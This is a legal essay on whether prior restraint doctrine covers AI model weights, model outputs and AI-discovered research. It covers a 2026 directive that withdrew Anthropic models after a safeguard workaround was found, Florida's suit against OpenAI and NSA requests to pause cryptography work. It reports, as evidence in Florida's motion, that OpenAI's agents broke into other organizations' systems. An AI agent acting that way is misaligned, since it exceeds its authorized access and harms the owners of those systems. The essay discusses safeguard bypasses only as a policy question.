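Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, has made the best-known case that model weights are not speech. He assumes that code counts as speech only where its expressive function outweighs its practical one. He argues that people use weights mainly to make a machine do something, not to communicate with each other. A typical model has billions of weights, and even an expert reading through them learns nothing without running the model or analyzing it by computer. He concludes that weights are like object code and that publishing them has no general protection. He would still protect the papers and source code that researchers publish along with them.

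The fact that people cannot read model weights is not enough to show that weights are not speech. Nobody can read the numbers on a DVD either, but a ban on selling a film on DVD is plainly a ban on the film. A filmmaker chose the film on the disc, and every player shows the same one, whereas the developer of a language model does not know in advance what it will write for a user. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of a chatbot that ranks Paul as the best Beatle when its user and everyone at the company that made it disagree. The article concludes that such answers are not well understood as communications from one person to another, though it accepts that some laws on AI systems could still violate the First Amendment.

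Supporters of protection argue that weights are scientific data, and that the records in *Sorrell* were data too. Researchers study weights to find out how models work, so a laboratory that publishes them with a paper lets others check its results. Rozenshtein answers that this is not their main use. That may be true, but Judge Nelson made much the same point about encryption code in dissent in *Bernstein*. Rozenshtein's stronger argument is that other cryptographers could learn Bernstein's method by reading his program, Snuffle, while researchers can't learn a model's methods by reading its weights.

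The second argument is based on what language models contain. Paradis, writing in Lawfare in 2024, called them models of expressive activity, or "pure speech", and concluded that restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny. He admitted that this is contestable. The argument also applies only to language models. The researcher's lock-opening model would emit radio signals, and a model trained to predict protein shapes produces coordinates.

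Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies instead on Americans' right to receive information whatever its source, and on the expressive choices developers make when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. For the second point, Barthold cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choice of posts as editorial judgment. Justice Barrett, concurring in that case, doubted that the protection would be as strong if a company left the choice to an AI tool. Barthold's argument is also mainly about a model's answers and design choices, which a company can make available without letting anyone copy the weights.

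The fourth argument is that weights are a tool for speaking, like a printing press. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink express nothing. This is the most promising argument for protecting weights. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to a federal agency, took a compatible position, arguing that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both publishing and using open models. But a tool gets only limited protection, so a city may apply its fire code to a print shop. By the same reasoning, a court would apply strict scrutiny to an order against releasing weights because the model expresses unwelcome opinions, but would probably apply intermediate scrutiny if the order were based on the model's ability to break into computers.

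The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required the video app's Chinese owner to sell it or have it banned in the United States. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny because the government was mainly concerned about the collection of users' data. They unanimously upheld the law. But Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks that a series of the Court's rulings has left the government little room to regulate models whose weights anyone can download.

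Because it is uncertain whether model weights are speech, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes that any licensing scheme for them include First Amendment protections either way. This is sensible because, if Congress omits the protections and a court later finds that weights are speech, the court could strike down the whole scheme, perhaps in the middle of an emergency. Including them would cause only a small delay if weights turn out not to be speech, and the government would still get a second opinion on its licensing decisions.

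The usual objection to such protections is that published weights cannot be recalled. *Freedman* allows a brief restraint while a judge decides, which largely answers this objection. An agency could hold a release for a fixed number of days, within which it would have to approve the release or file suit.

Procedure doesn't settle the harder question of what an agency must prove when it takes a developer to court over weights. Maryland's censors had to prove that a film was obscene, and so unprotected. If weights are fully protected speech, the agency will have to meet something close to the Stewart test, and it will nearly always lose. If they are a tool, evidence of a serious and real risk may be enough. Congress can write a standard into the statute, but the courts will decide whether it is strict enough.

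### The directive of June 12, 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the company had to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

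The department acted after researchers, reportedly at Amazon, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the workaround would make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that it had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. On July 1 the company restored Fable 5 worldwide. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with officials on future models and report malicious activity, and that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations.

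In form, the directive was a prior restraint, because it required a license in advance. Export lawyers call it an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it now needs permission for a particular kind of export. If what it restricted was speech, it had none of the safeguards that *Freedman* requires:

| Safeguard | Encryption rules in *Bernstein* | Directive of June 12 |
|---|---|---|
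| Short, fixed time limit | 90 days, then none once the President had the case | Open-ended; Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply |
| Government goes to court and proves its case | No; the applicant had to seek a license | No; Anthropic had to seek a license or negotiate |
| Prompt decision by a judge | None provided | None provided; the restriction ended after 19 days of private negotiation |
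| Definite standards | Broad discretion over national security and foreign policy | No public criteria |

Whether the directive restricted speech depends on which of three things it stopped. Model weights are Anthropic's weakest basis for a speech claim. They never left its servers, so a rule about weights would have affected only foreign employees who worked with them directly.

The models' answers are much closer to speech. Anthropic's users ask for explanations, translations and legal research as well as code. The order cut off all of these answers to prevent some dangerous ones, much as Minnesota closed the *Saturday Press* because of some of its articles. The government could reply that a chatbot is a service and that the order was meant to get its broken safety feature repaired. That fairly describes the government's motive. But the feared harm came partly from information the model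 would give people about attacking computers, and a rule meant to keep information from people is hard to call unrelated to communication.

The third candidate is access, meaning the ability to use the running model. Rozenshtein's 2024 argument helps Anthropic's customers here. He accepted that the First Amendment might protect people's ability to use a model, but thought that restrictions on weights would seldom interfere with it because most people use models that run on a company's own computers. The directive cut off that kind of use.

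The government would also point out that its letter did not restrict Americans. Foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, although foreigners living in the United States do. Americans lost access to the models because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. But courts take such side effects seriously. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card to the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad, and losing a service is a greater burden than returning a card.

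Arguments that strengthen the government's legal authority for the directive can weaken its First Amendment defense. The Commerce Department may restrict a "release" of controlled technology to foreigners. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department has not treated potential access alone as a release, and has classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Users of Fable 5 see its answers, not its weights or source code. On that view, the directive may not have been about speech, but the department probably had no power to issue it. The department could argue instead that the answers themselves are controlled technology, because the rules cover "information necessary" to develop certain items. That argument would strengthen its authority, but it would also imply that the department had ordered a company to stop conveying information.

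A judge would probably have asked only the narrower question of whether access to a model is an export. Legion Legaltech, a company that sued on June 23, argued among other things that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from a related sanctions law. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, asking at about the same time which people outside the laboratories could bring a First Amendment case and what facts would suit it best. A strong plaintiff would be an American who used Fable 5 for writing or research unrelated to computer security, because she could show what she lost and the government could not easily say that her questions were dangerous.

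The Atlantic Council's proposals would supply some of what the directive lacked. They include public criteria, an appeals process, a written finding that reaches Congress within 48 hours, and emergency orders that expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. These changes would make such orders easier to contest, but they would not satisfy *Freedman* if the models' answers are speech. Officials would still not have to go to court, and the 19-day shutdown would have ended before the order needed renewal.

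### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida sought something broader in September 2026, but through a court. The state sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in June. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accused the company of hiding serious risks and marketing the chatbot to children. A federal judge returned the case to the state courts in September, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports. On September 28, Attorney General Uthmeier asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction.

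Uthmeier's motion sought an order requiring OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop misrepresenting how safe and accurate it is (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The motion also objected to the chatbot's use of first-person language and to how it prolongs conversations. Uthmeier justified the first request by arguing that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

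The request to stop development is the hardest to describe as a prior restraint, because training a model communicates nothing to anyone. OpenAI could argue that the First Amendment also protects the making of speech, since a state could otherwise suppress books by banning writing. Barthold would add that choosing training data is an editorial act. But Florida's evidence for this request was largely about conduct. It cited incidents in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into other organizations' systems. An order based on those incidents would target what the models do, so a court that found any speech at stake would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. A court would still have to decide whether the phrase "independent safety guardrails" is clear enough for OpenAI to know what it must do.

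Some of the smaller requests raise harder speech questions. A ban on saying "I" dictates ChatGPT's wording because of how that wording affects readers. Keeping minors away from the chatbot would cut them off from much lawful information, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. The request about misrepresentation is the easiest to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

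The motion also argued that OpenAI had endorsed the idea, since its leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Public support for regulation does not waive a constitutional right, and a company may favor a law that also binds all its competitors while opposing an order that applies to it alone. The statements might still affect the balance of hardships in the ordinary injunction test, because a company that has called for a slowdown will find it harder to argue that one would ruin it.

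## Government requests and review before publication

An official who wants to keep a finding out of print can ask the researcher's employer to withhold it instead of going to court. The First Amendment allows this if the official only tries to persuade, because officials may express views too. But if the employer could reasonably understand the request as a threat, courts treat it as censorship, and the presumption against prior restraints can apply even without a court order.

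### Notices to a Rhode Island book distributor

The rule comes from *Bantam Books*, the 1963 case that is also the source of the "heavy presumption". In 1956 Rhode Island set up a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. Its members could investigate and recommend prosecutions, but they could not ban a book or fine anyone. They listed publications they thought "objectionable" for readers under 18 and sent notices to Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesale distributor for several New York publishers. In the notices, the commission asked for the firm's "cooperation", mentioned that the local police had the list, and added that it had a duty to recommend prosecution of people who sold obscenity. A police officer then visited to see what the firm had done. Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *American Constitutionalism* that Silverstein pulled the listed books, returned unsold copies and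 ordered no more.

Four publishers sued. The state argued that it had banned nothing and was only advising booksellers of their rights. In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, eight to one. Justice Brennan accepted that Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring the notices, but wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". The state conceded that several of the listed books were not legally obscene, so the commission had suppressed protected speech without a trial. The syllabus calls this a system of "prior administrative restraints" without notice, a hearing or review by a judge.

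Justice Harlan, dissenting, thought that a distributor who disagreed could sue, or wait to be prosecuted and defend himself in court. That assumes a distributor will risk prosecution for someone else's book. Silverstein had plenty of other titles to sell and little reason to fight for these. A large company that gets an official request to drop one line of research similarly has other work to pursue and little reason to resist.

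Brennan still allowed law enforcement officers to consult a distributor privately before going to court if they were genuinely helping the distributor comply with a valid law.

### Persuasion and coercion

The U.S. Supreme Court restated the rule in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA) sold its members insurance, some of which broke state law. According to the NRA, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, soon after a school shooting in February 2018. She allegedly told them she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and they agreed. In April she sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA.

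A federal appeals court had found the letters polite and the meeting ordinary law enforcement. The justices unanimously disagreed. They had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true, because the case had not reached the evidence. Justice Sotomayor wrote that a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action", made in order to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts usually consider four things:

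- the official's wording and tone;
- the official's power over the recipient;
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat;
- whether the message mentioned bad consequences.

None of these decides the case alone. A strongly worded letter is more frightening from a federal prosecutor than from a school board in another state. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to punish them. The fact that some of the insurance was illegal was no defense. But the Court also cited an earlier decision in which a court doubted that officials violate anyone's rights by criticizing or embarrassing a company without threatening a sanction.

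According to Hudson (2024), Justice Gorsuch stressed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* that coercion is the critical question, while Justice Jackson cautioned that the coercion must also violate the plaintiff's First Amendment rights. NetChoice, an internet trade association, takes Jackson to mean that a retaliation claim may fit better than a prior restraint claim when officials attack a speaker's business relationships rather than the speech itself.

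A researcher who says that officials pressured her into silence would therefore have to prove that:

1. a reasonable person would have understood the officials' conduct as a threat or a conditional offer;
2. they acted to suppress her speech;
3. the First Amendment protects what they suppressed;
4. they caused her silence, and a court order would help to end it.

The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) failed to meet the fourth requirement. They blamed federal officials for social media companies' removal of posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because the companies had their own reasons for removing posts, and the plaintiffs had not shown that officials were likely to cause further removals.

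If the researcher proves all four, the government has to overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraint. That presumption isn't limited to restraints that target a viewpoint. The Rhode Island commission objected to books for their sexual content rather than their opinions, and the gag order in *Nebraska Press* favored no side. These cases weaken the objection the government might raise that *Vullo* emphasizes viewpoint and protects "disfavored" views, whereas an agency worried about code-breaking doesn't care what opinions a cryptographer holds.

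### Cryptographers and the NSA, 1977–81

In the mid-1970s, university researchers began to publish serious work on encryption, a subject few people outside the National Security Agency (NSA) had studied. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published much of this work and ran conferences on it. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as an IEEE member, warned the institute that its members might be breaking the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which required a license to export technical data about encryption. At a conference that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford followed a university lawyer's advice and presented two students' results himself so that they would not bear the legal risk.

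The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that no NSA official had prompted the letter, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). That finding would make it hard to call the letter state coercion, although the letter had some of the same effect.

The NSA itself was responsible for the next incident. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a cipher device and received an order to keep it secret. After the press publicized his case, an NSA committee found the order unwarranted. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's director, called it a bureaucratic error, because the material was already in the open literature. Middle managers had been making such decisions, and nobody inside the agency had a way to challenge them. Inman then personally approved a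 secrecy order on a voice scrambler, although his reviewers were divided over it. He thought the agency should "err on the side of national security" when in doubt.

Both orders came under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If the head of a defense agency concludes that disclosing an invention "would be detrimental to the national security", the patent office must order the applicant to keep it secret. No judge has to approve the order, the agency can renew it every year, and an applicant who disobeys can be imprisoned for up to two years. The House Committee on Government Operations found that the main military patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders in 40 years. No court had reviewed whether an order was appropriate or whether the act complied with the First Amendment. Inventors may claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945. The act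 applies only to people who seek a patent, and it cannot make public material secret again. Inman said that he would not have questioned Davida's work if Davida had published it in a journal. A researcher who breaks a cipher can also publish in a journal, and a purely mathematical attack is probably not patentable.

The arms export rules also covered researchers who did not want a patent. President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked the Justice Department whether the rules were constitutional. On May 11, 1978, its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered that they were unconstitutional as applied to ideas that private scientists develop without government supervision or support. According to a summary of its opinion, *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, the reason was that the license requirement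 was a prior restraint "without meaningful safeguards".

The opinion did not bind any court, and the State Department kept the license system. When the department proposed revised rules in 1981, the Office of Legal Counsel still saw a constitutional problem and urged it to narrow the rules itself rather than leave that to judges. Another opinion, the Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, suggests an alternative to licensing, since rules that punished disclosure afterward could cover far more conduct than rules that required a license first.

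In 1978 Inman indicated that the NSA would like powers similar to those in the Atomic Energy Act. In a speech the following January, he said he knew of no law limiting the publication of private cryptographic research within the United States. He feared that scholars would rediscover some of the agency's code-breaking methods and that foreign governments would then improve their codes.

The NSA could also offer researchers funding. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant. The foundation offered to fund only the part of his proposal that did not interest the NSA. The next day Inman telephoned and offered to pay for the rest. Adleman declined because he worried that the NSA might classify his work and cut off his funds if he objected. This is a hard case under *Vullo*. Inman made no threat, but Adleman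 had lost funding from an agency with no interest in secrecy and could replace it only with money from one that might want his results kept secret.

Congress gave the NSA no new power over publication, but in February 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, proposed voluntary review. Authors would send the NSA their papers before publication, the agency could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse without penalty. Davida was a member of the group and dissented. Over the following years, some cryptographers took part and others ignored the scheme. Because refusal carried no penalty, the scheme was persuasion by the standard of *Bantam Books*, and it did little to stop an author who was sure she should publish.

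### Two papers on bird flu

A similar request in biology ended in publication. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, working separately with American government funding, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. On December 20 the government announced that its biosecurity advisory board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

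The board could not issue orders. The journals would consider cuts if the government set up a way to give the omitted details to scientists who needed them, but it never did. In January 2012 the researchers announced a pause in such experiments. A World Health Organization meeting in February favored full publication, and in March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods included.

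The funding gave the U.S. government some leverage, since both laboratories would need grants again. But the journals set a condition and published when they chose, which is good evidence that they felt free to refuse. The Dutch government, by contrast, required Fouchier to get an export license before he could send his paper to *Science*.

### The cryptography requests of 2026

In late 2026 the NSA again tried to influence cryptographic research, this time by researchers at AI companies. Part of the account comes from official statements. *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (PBS News, 2026) reports the agency's December 2 announcement that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately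 found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and making it harder for their models to help anyone develop new attacks.

Neither statement mentions a request to stop research. The claim that there was one comes from unnamed sources. *The New York Times* reported it first, on December 3, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters published a fuller account on December 6, which Geo News reprinted as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Axios published another the same day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

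| Claim from unnamed sources | Reported by | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with it | *The New York Times*, as told by Faisal | The wording, and whether the NSA mentioned consequences |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused | Reuters, in Geo News | VandeHei found it unclear whether every laboratory did |
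| The NSA may require security clearances for sensitive work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do | Reuters, in Geo News | Whether these would be formal rules, who would enforce them and how widely they would apply |
| The administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models | VandeHei | Which models, when and under what authority |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming the requests in public. On a December 6 podcast, he called the handling of such work "the kind of decision that the government correctly has decided they get to make". The word "correctly" suggests that he agreed, but the rest of the sentence describes a decision the government had already made rather than a request.

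### Cooperation or coercion

The companies had good reasons to cooperate, and none of the reports about the NSA describes a threat. They found the weaknesses and took them to the government themselves. Their systems rely on vulnerable cryptography, which they do not expect to finish replacing until the first half of 2027. Security researchers also routinely delay publication while others make repairs. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, praises such patience in a related case. In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its results on the mathematics behind the newer encryption standards, and outside experts published an assessment when the results came out.

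The argument that such requests are coercive rests on the government's power over these companies. The NSA does not license AI models, but the Rhode Island commission could not punish booksellers either. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a recent executive order lets the NSA's director decide when the government may share its assessments of advanced models with developers. In June, the Commerce Department's directive had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026), the Defense Secretary had declared the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, in a dispute over military use of its technology. If officials have also been holding back unreleased models, a company waiting for approval has a strong reason to grant an unrelated request, much as Lloyd's did.

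Anthropic also lost nearly two months to the pause, according to one of the sources in the Reuters report, at a time when some estimates placed Chinese models only 90 days behind. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies would have had little reason to include that view if they had fully agreed with the pause.

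The public evidence shows that the government had power and that the pause was reluctant, but it does not show a threat. The NRA, by contrast, could describe a particular meeting and bargain. A judge would probably dismiss a complaint that only listed what the government could do to AI companies, because otherwise every request from a powerful agency would be unconstitutional. A single message linking the pause to the release of a model would change that. The government could not rely much on Brennan's exception for private consultation, because it covers help in complying with a valid law, and no statute generally forbids Americans to publish their own cryptographic research.

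A plaintiff would also have to separate speech from laboratory work. Consultation about "what to disclose and when" concerns publication, which the First Amendment protects. A pause in experiments is harder to describe as a restraint on speech, although it prevents the papers that would have reported the results.

The proposals in the Reuters report would be easier to challenge if they became binding, because challengers would not have to prove that the government had made a hidden threat. A rule giving the NSA a first look would be a reporting duty if researchers could publish the same day they sent the agency a copy. If they had to wait for permission, it would be a licensing scheme, and the Justice Department's 1978 opinion would count against it. The scheme would also lack the *Freedman* safeguards unless the rule supplied them.

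Security clearances might restrict publication more than giving the government a first look at findings would. People who accept a clearance promise to keep what they learn secret, and often to submit their writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such a promise against a former CIA officer and gave the government the profits from his book, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. Howard Morland refused a clearance in the *Progressive* case to avoid these restrictions. A researcher who had to accept a clearance to keep her job would give up much of her First Amendment claim, unless she could show that the government had coerced her into signing.

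One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could have their work classified and be unable to read it. President Carter's 1978 order on secrecy did not allow officials to classify private research that used no classified information unless the government acquired a property interest in it. President Obama's 2009 order also covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Under rules like these, the NSA could classify a company's findings only if a contract or some other arrangement gave the government ownership or control of them.

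### Who could sue

The companies have the clearest claim. They received the requests, know what officials told them and could show what the pause cost them. But they are the least likely to sue, because they need the government's goodwill for contracts and future releases.

An employee who wants to publish has more reason to sue, but her case is weaker. Her employer is a private company and may keep its research secret for its own reasons. She would have to show that the company would let her publish if the NSA withdrew its request, and the joint statement suggests that it might not. *Murthy* makes this requirement a serious obstacle. Customers who want to use a model to test a cipher would have the same difficulty, since the companies present the new limits as their own.

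The legal position of outside cryptographers depends partly on whether they promised secrecy, and to whom. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, those who know about the unpublished findings are sworn to secrecy. If they made that promise to a company, they face a contract claim if they publish and have no obvious case against the government. If they made it to the government, the precedent in *Snepp* is against them. A cryptographer who found the same weakness independently has promised nothing, but the NSA is not reported to have asked her to do anything. She could sue if officials threatened her or if a binding rule covered her work.

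Under *Bantam Books*, people can challenge government pressure even if officials never contacted them. The commission wrote to the distributor, but the publishers won because their books were taken off sale. A university scientist could make a similar argument if a laboratory, under pressure from the NSA, withdrew a joint paper that was ready for publication. She would still need evidence of the pressure, which the government would probably try to withhold as a state secret.

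Any of these plaintiffs should ask for an order ending the pressure rather than for money. The encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* records that the NRA won in the Supreme Court in 2024, but that the appeals court dismissed its suit the next year. The appeals court held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Federal officials have even more protection, because the Supreme Court has largely barred damages suits against them for violating the First Amendment.

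## Whether an AI finding could meet the standard

If an author refuses a request to wait, the government has to ask a judge for an order, and its chances of getting one depend heavily on what she has found. The table compares six kinds of finding. It assumes that the author is an American who worked independently, has not promised anyone secrecy and wants to publish to everyone. The third column applies the Stewart test, and the next two apply Burger's questions from *Nebraska Press*.

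| Finding | Does a statute authorize an injunction? | Is grave harm nearly certain, direct, immediate and irreparable? | Would an order work? | Would something narrower do? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report that a model has a dangerous capability | No | No | Rarely, because others publish similar reports | Yes: leave out working examples | The government loses |
| A way past a model's safeguards | No | Usually not | For a few weeks at most | Yes: repair the safeguard or switch off the feature | The government loses |
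| A break of cryptography in use | No | Not on the facts of December 2026 | Until others find the same weakness | Usually: upgrade, and delay the key step | The government loses, but could win on worse facts |
| An AI-designed method for making a pathogen more dangerous | Only against weapons work | Grave and irreparable, but uncertain and indirect | Perhaps, if few people can find the method | Partly: give the details only to vetted scientists | The government should lose, but a judge may hesitate |
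| Nuclear weapon data produced by a model | Yes | Irreparable, but slow and uncertain | Poorly, if others can ask the same model | Partly: block the model's answers and guard the material | The government may win, as it did in 1979 |
| A training method that speeds up AI progress | No | No | Probably for months | Yes: regulate the training itself | The government loses |

### Capability reports and ways past safeguards

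A capability report describes what a model can do, but not how to do it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, produces such reports. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, cites its results for a simulated multi-step cyberattack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten tries, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. An order to hide the first figure would have protected very little, because a rival's model could do nearly as well.

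American officials have made similar announcements. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other agencies wrote that the newest models could solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, and that this had "real implications" for cryptography. Having published that, the government could hardly swear that a professor's report of a model with similar abilities would surely damage the nation.

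The government could reply that knowing something is possible saves rivals from wasted effort. In Las Vegas in 2005, researchers set out to break Cisco routers because Lynn had just shown that it could be done. But they still had to do the work themselves, and the word "direct" in the Stewart test excludes harm that depends on so many later choices.

If a report includes working examples, a judge should treat each one as a separate finding. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The company published both attacks in July and noted that neither affected any system in use. In December, after finding weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on, it withheld its methods.

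A method for bypassing a model's safeguards looks more dangerous, because readers can try it the same day. The Commerce Department thought one serious enough to justify its June 12 directive. Yet no statute clearly authorizes a court to stop someone from publishing such a method. Judge O'Toole thought the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act did not apply to a lecture. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects copyrighted works, and its section on injunctions forbids prior restraints on speech protected by the First Amendment.

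The harm depends on what the unguarded model adds to what attackers already have. Krikorian points out that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, released capable models that anyone could download around the time of the directive. He concedes that this does not prove those models matched Mythos. He is not neutral, since Mozilla's Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found. More than 80 security leaders also called the shutdown reckless, partly because similar abilities already existed elsewhere.

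Krikorian's figures also support the government's case. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, and their maintainers had repaired 97, about 6 percent. If criminals could find flaws that fast, repairs would fall far behind. But he adds that most of these flaws do not amount to a working attack, so an attacker would still have to build one and choose a victim.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can nearly always end the danger by repairing the safeguard or switching off the affected feature. A judge should expect the company to do this before silencing a researcher. A short delay makes sense if one technique works on several companies' models and all of them need time for repairs, but security researchers routinely agree to such delays without a court order. If the model's weights are public, no company can repair the copies already downloaded,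 so an order would have no natural end date.

### An academic finds the same cryptographic weakness

Many AI findings about cryptography would never reach court. In late November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the newest encryption. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026), in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, call these results theoretical because they concern large quantum computers and impractically large keys. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported privately to the government are a harder case because they affect cryptography in use.

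Suppose a mathematician at a state university finds one of the same weaknesses in January 2027, using published papers and a model that anyone can download. She has no security clearance, defense funding or contract with an AI company. She tells the NSA that she will post her paper in three weeks. The agency asks her to wait until the end of June, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have moved their systems to the post-quantum standards. These newer algorithms are designed to withstand quantum computers and do not share the weakness. She refuses, and the government sues for an injunction that would last until June 30.

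The government would begin with secrets in encrypted messages that adversaries have already copied. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. A new algorithm would protect future messages but not those copies, and if publishing the paper let a foreign intelligence service read them, nobody could make them secret again. The advisory described the discoveries, together with older concerns about quantum computers, as a "significant threat" and noted that critical infrastructure depends on cryptography.

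The government's lawyers would then have to explain two awkward statements. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic, the companies wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Three days earlier, the NSA and its partner agencies had written that the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". The lawyers' best answer is that both statements apply only while the method is secret. The companies also wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods, and publication would remove those protections.

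The lawyers would add that the order is modest because it would last about five months and the mathematician could still announce that she had found a weakness. They would cite *Holder*, which allowed the government to rely on "informed judgment" about national security.

The mathematician would answer that no statute authorizes the order, because section 798 of the Espionage Act covers only classified information and officials cannot classify her private work.

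She would then consider the stored messages, which the order would do little to protect. A foreign service that copied messages last year could still read them after the order expired. A five-month order would help only with secrets that will be out of date by summer and with live systems, such as the digital signatures computers use to check whether a software update is genuine. To protect the stored copies, an order might have to last for decades, and by then others would almost certainly have found the weakness.

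They might find it much sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, and she made hers without their unreleased models. Geo News reported estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, and the weaknesses came from models that existed by October, when Anthropic reportedly paused this work, a Chinese laboratory might have an equally capable model by January, months before the companies finish their repairs. This is a rough guess, because the estimates may be wrong and a model won't find a weakness unless someone directs it to the right problem.

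By then, though, several people had publicly hinted at the right problem. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might break the mathematics behind public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely. After a private briefing, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume the danger covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of such encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA, in its guidance, told operators of sensitive networks to remove several cryptographic methods, including some that websites widely use.

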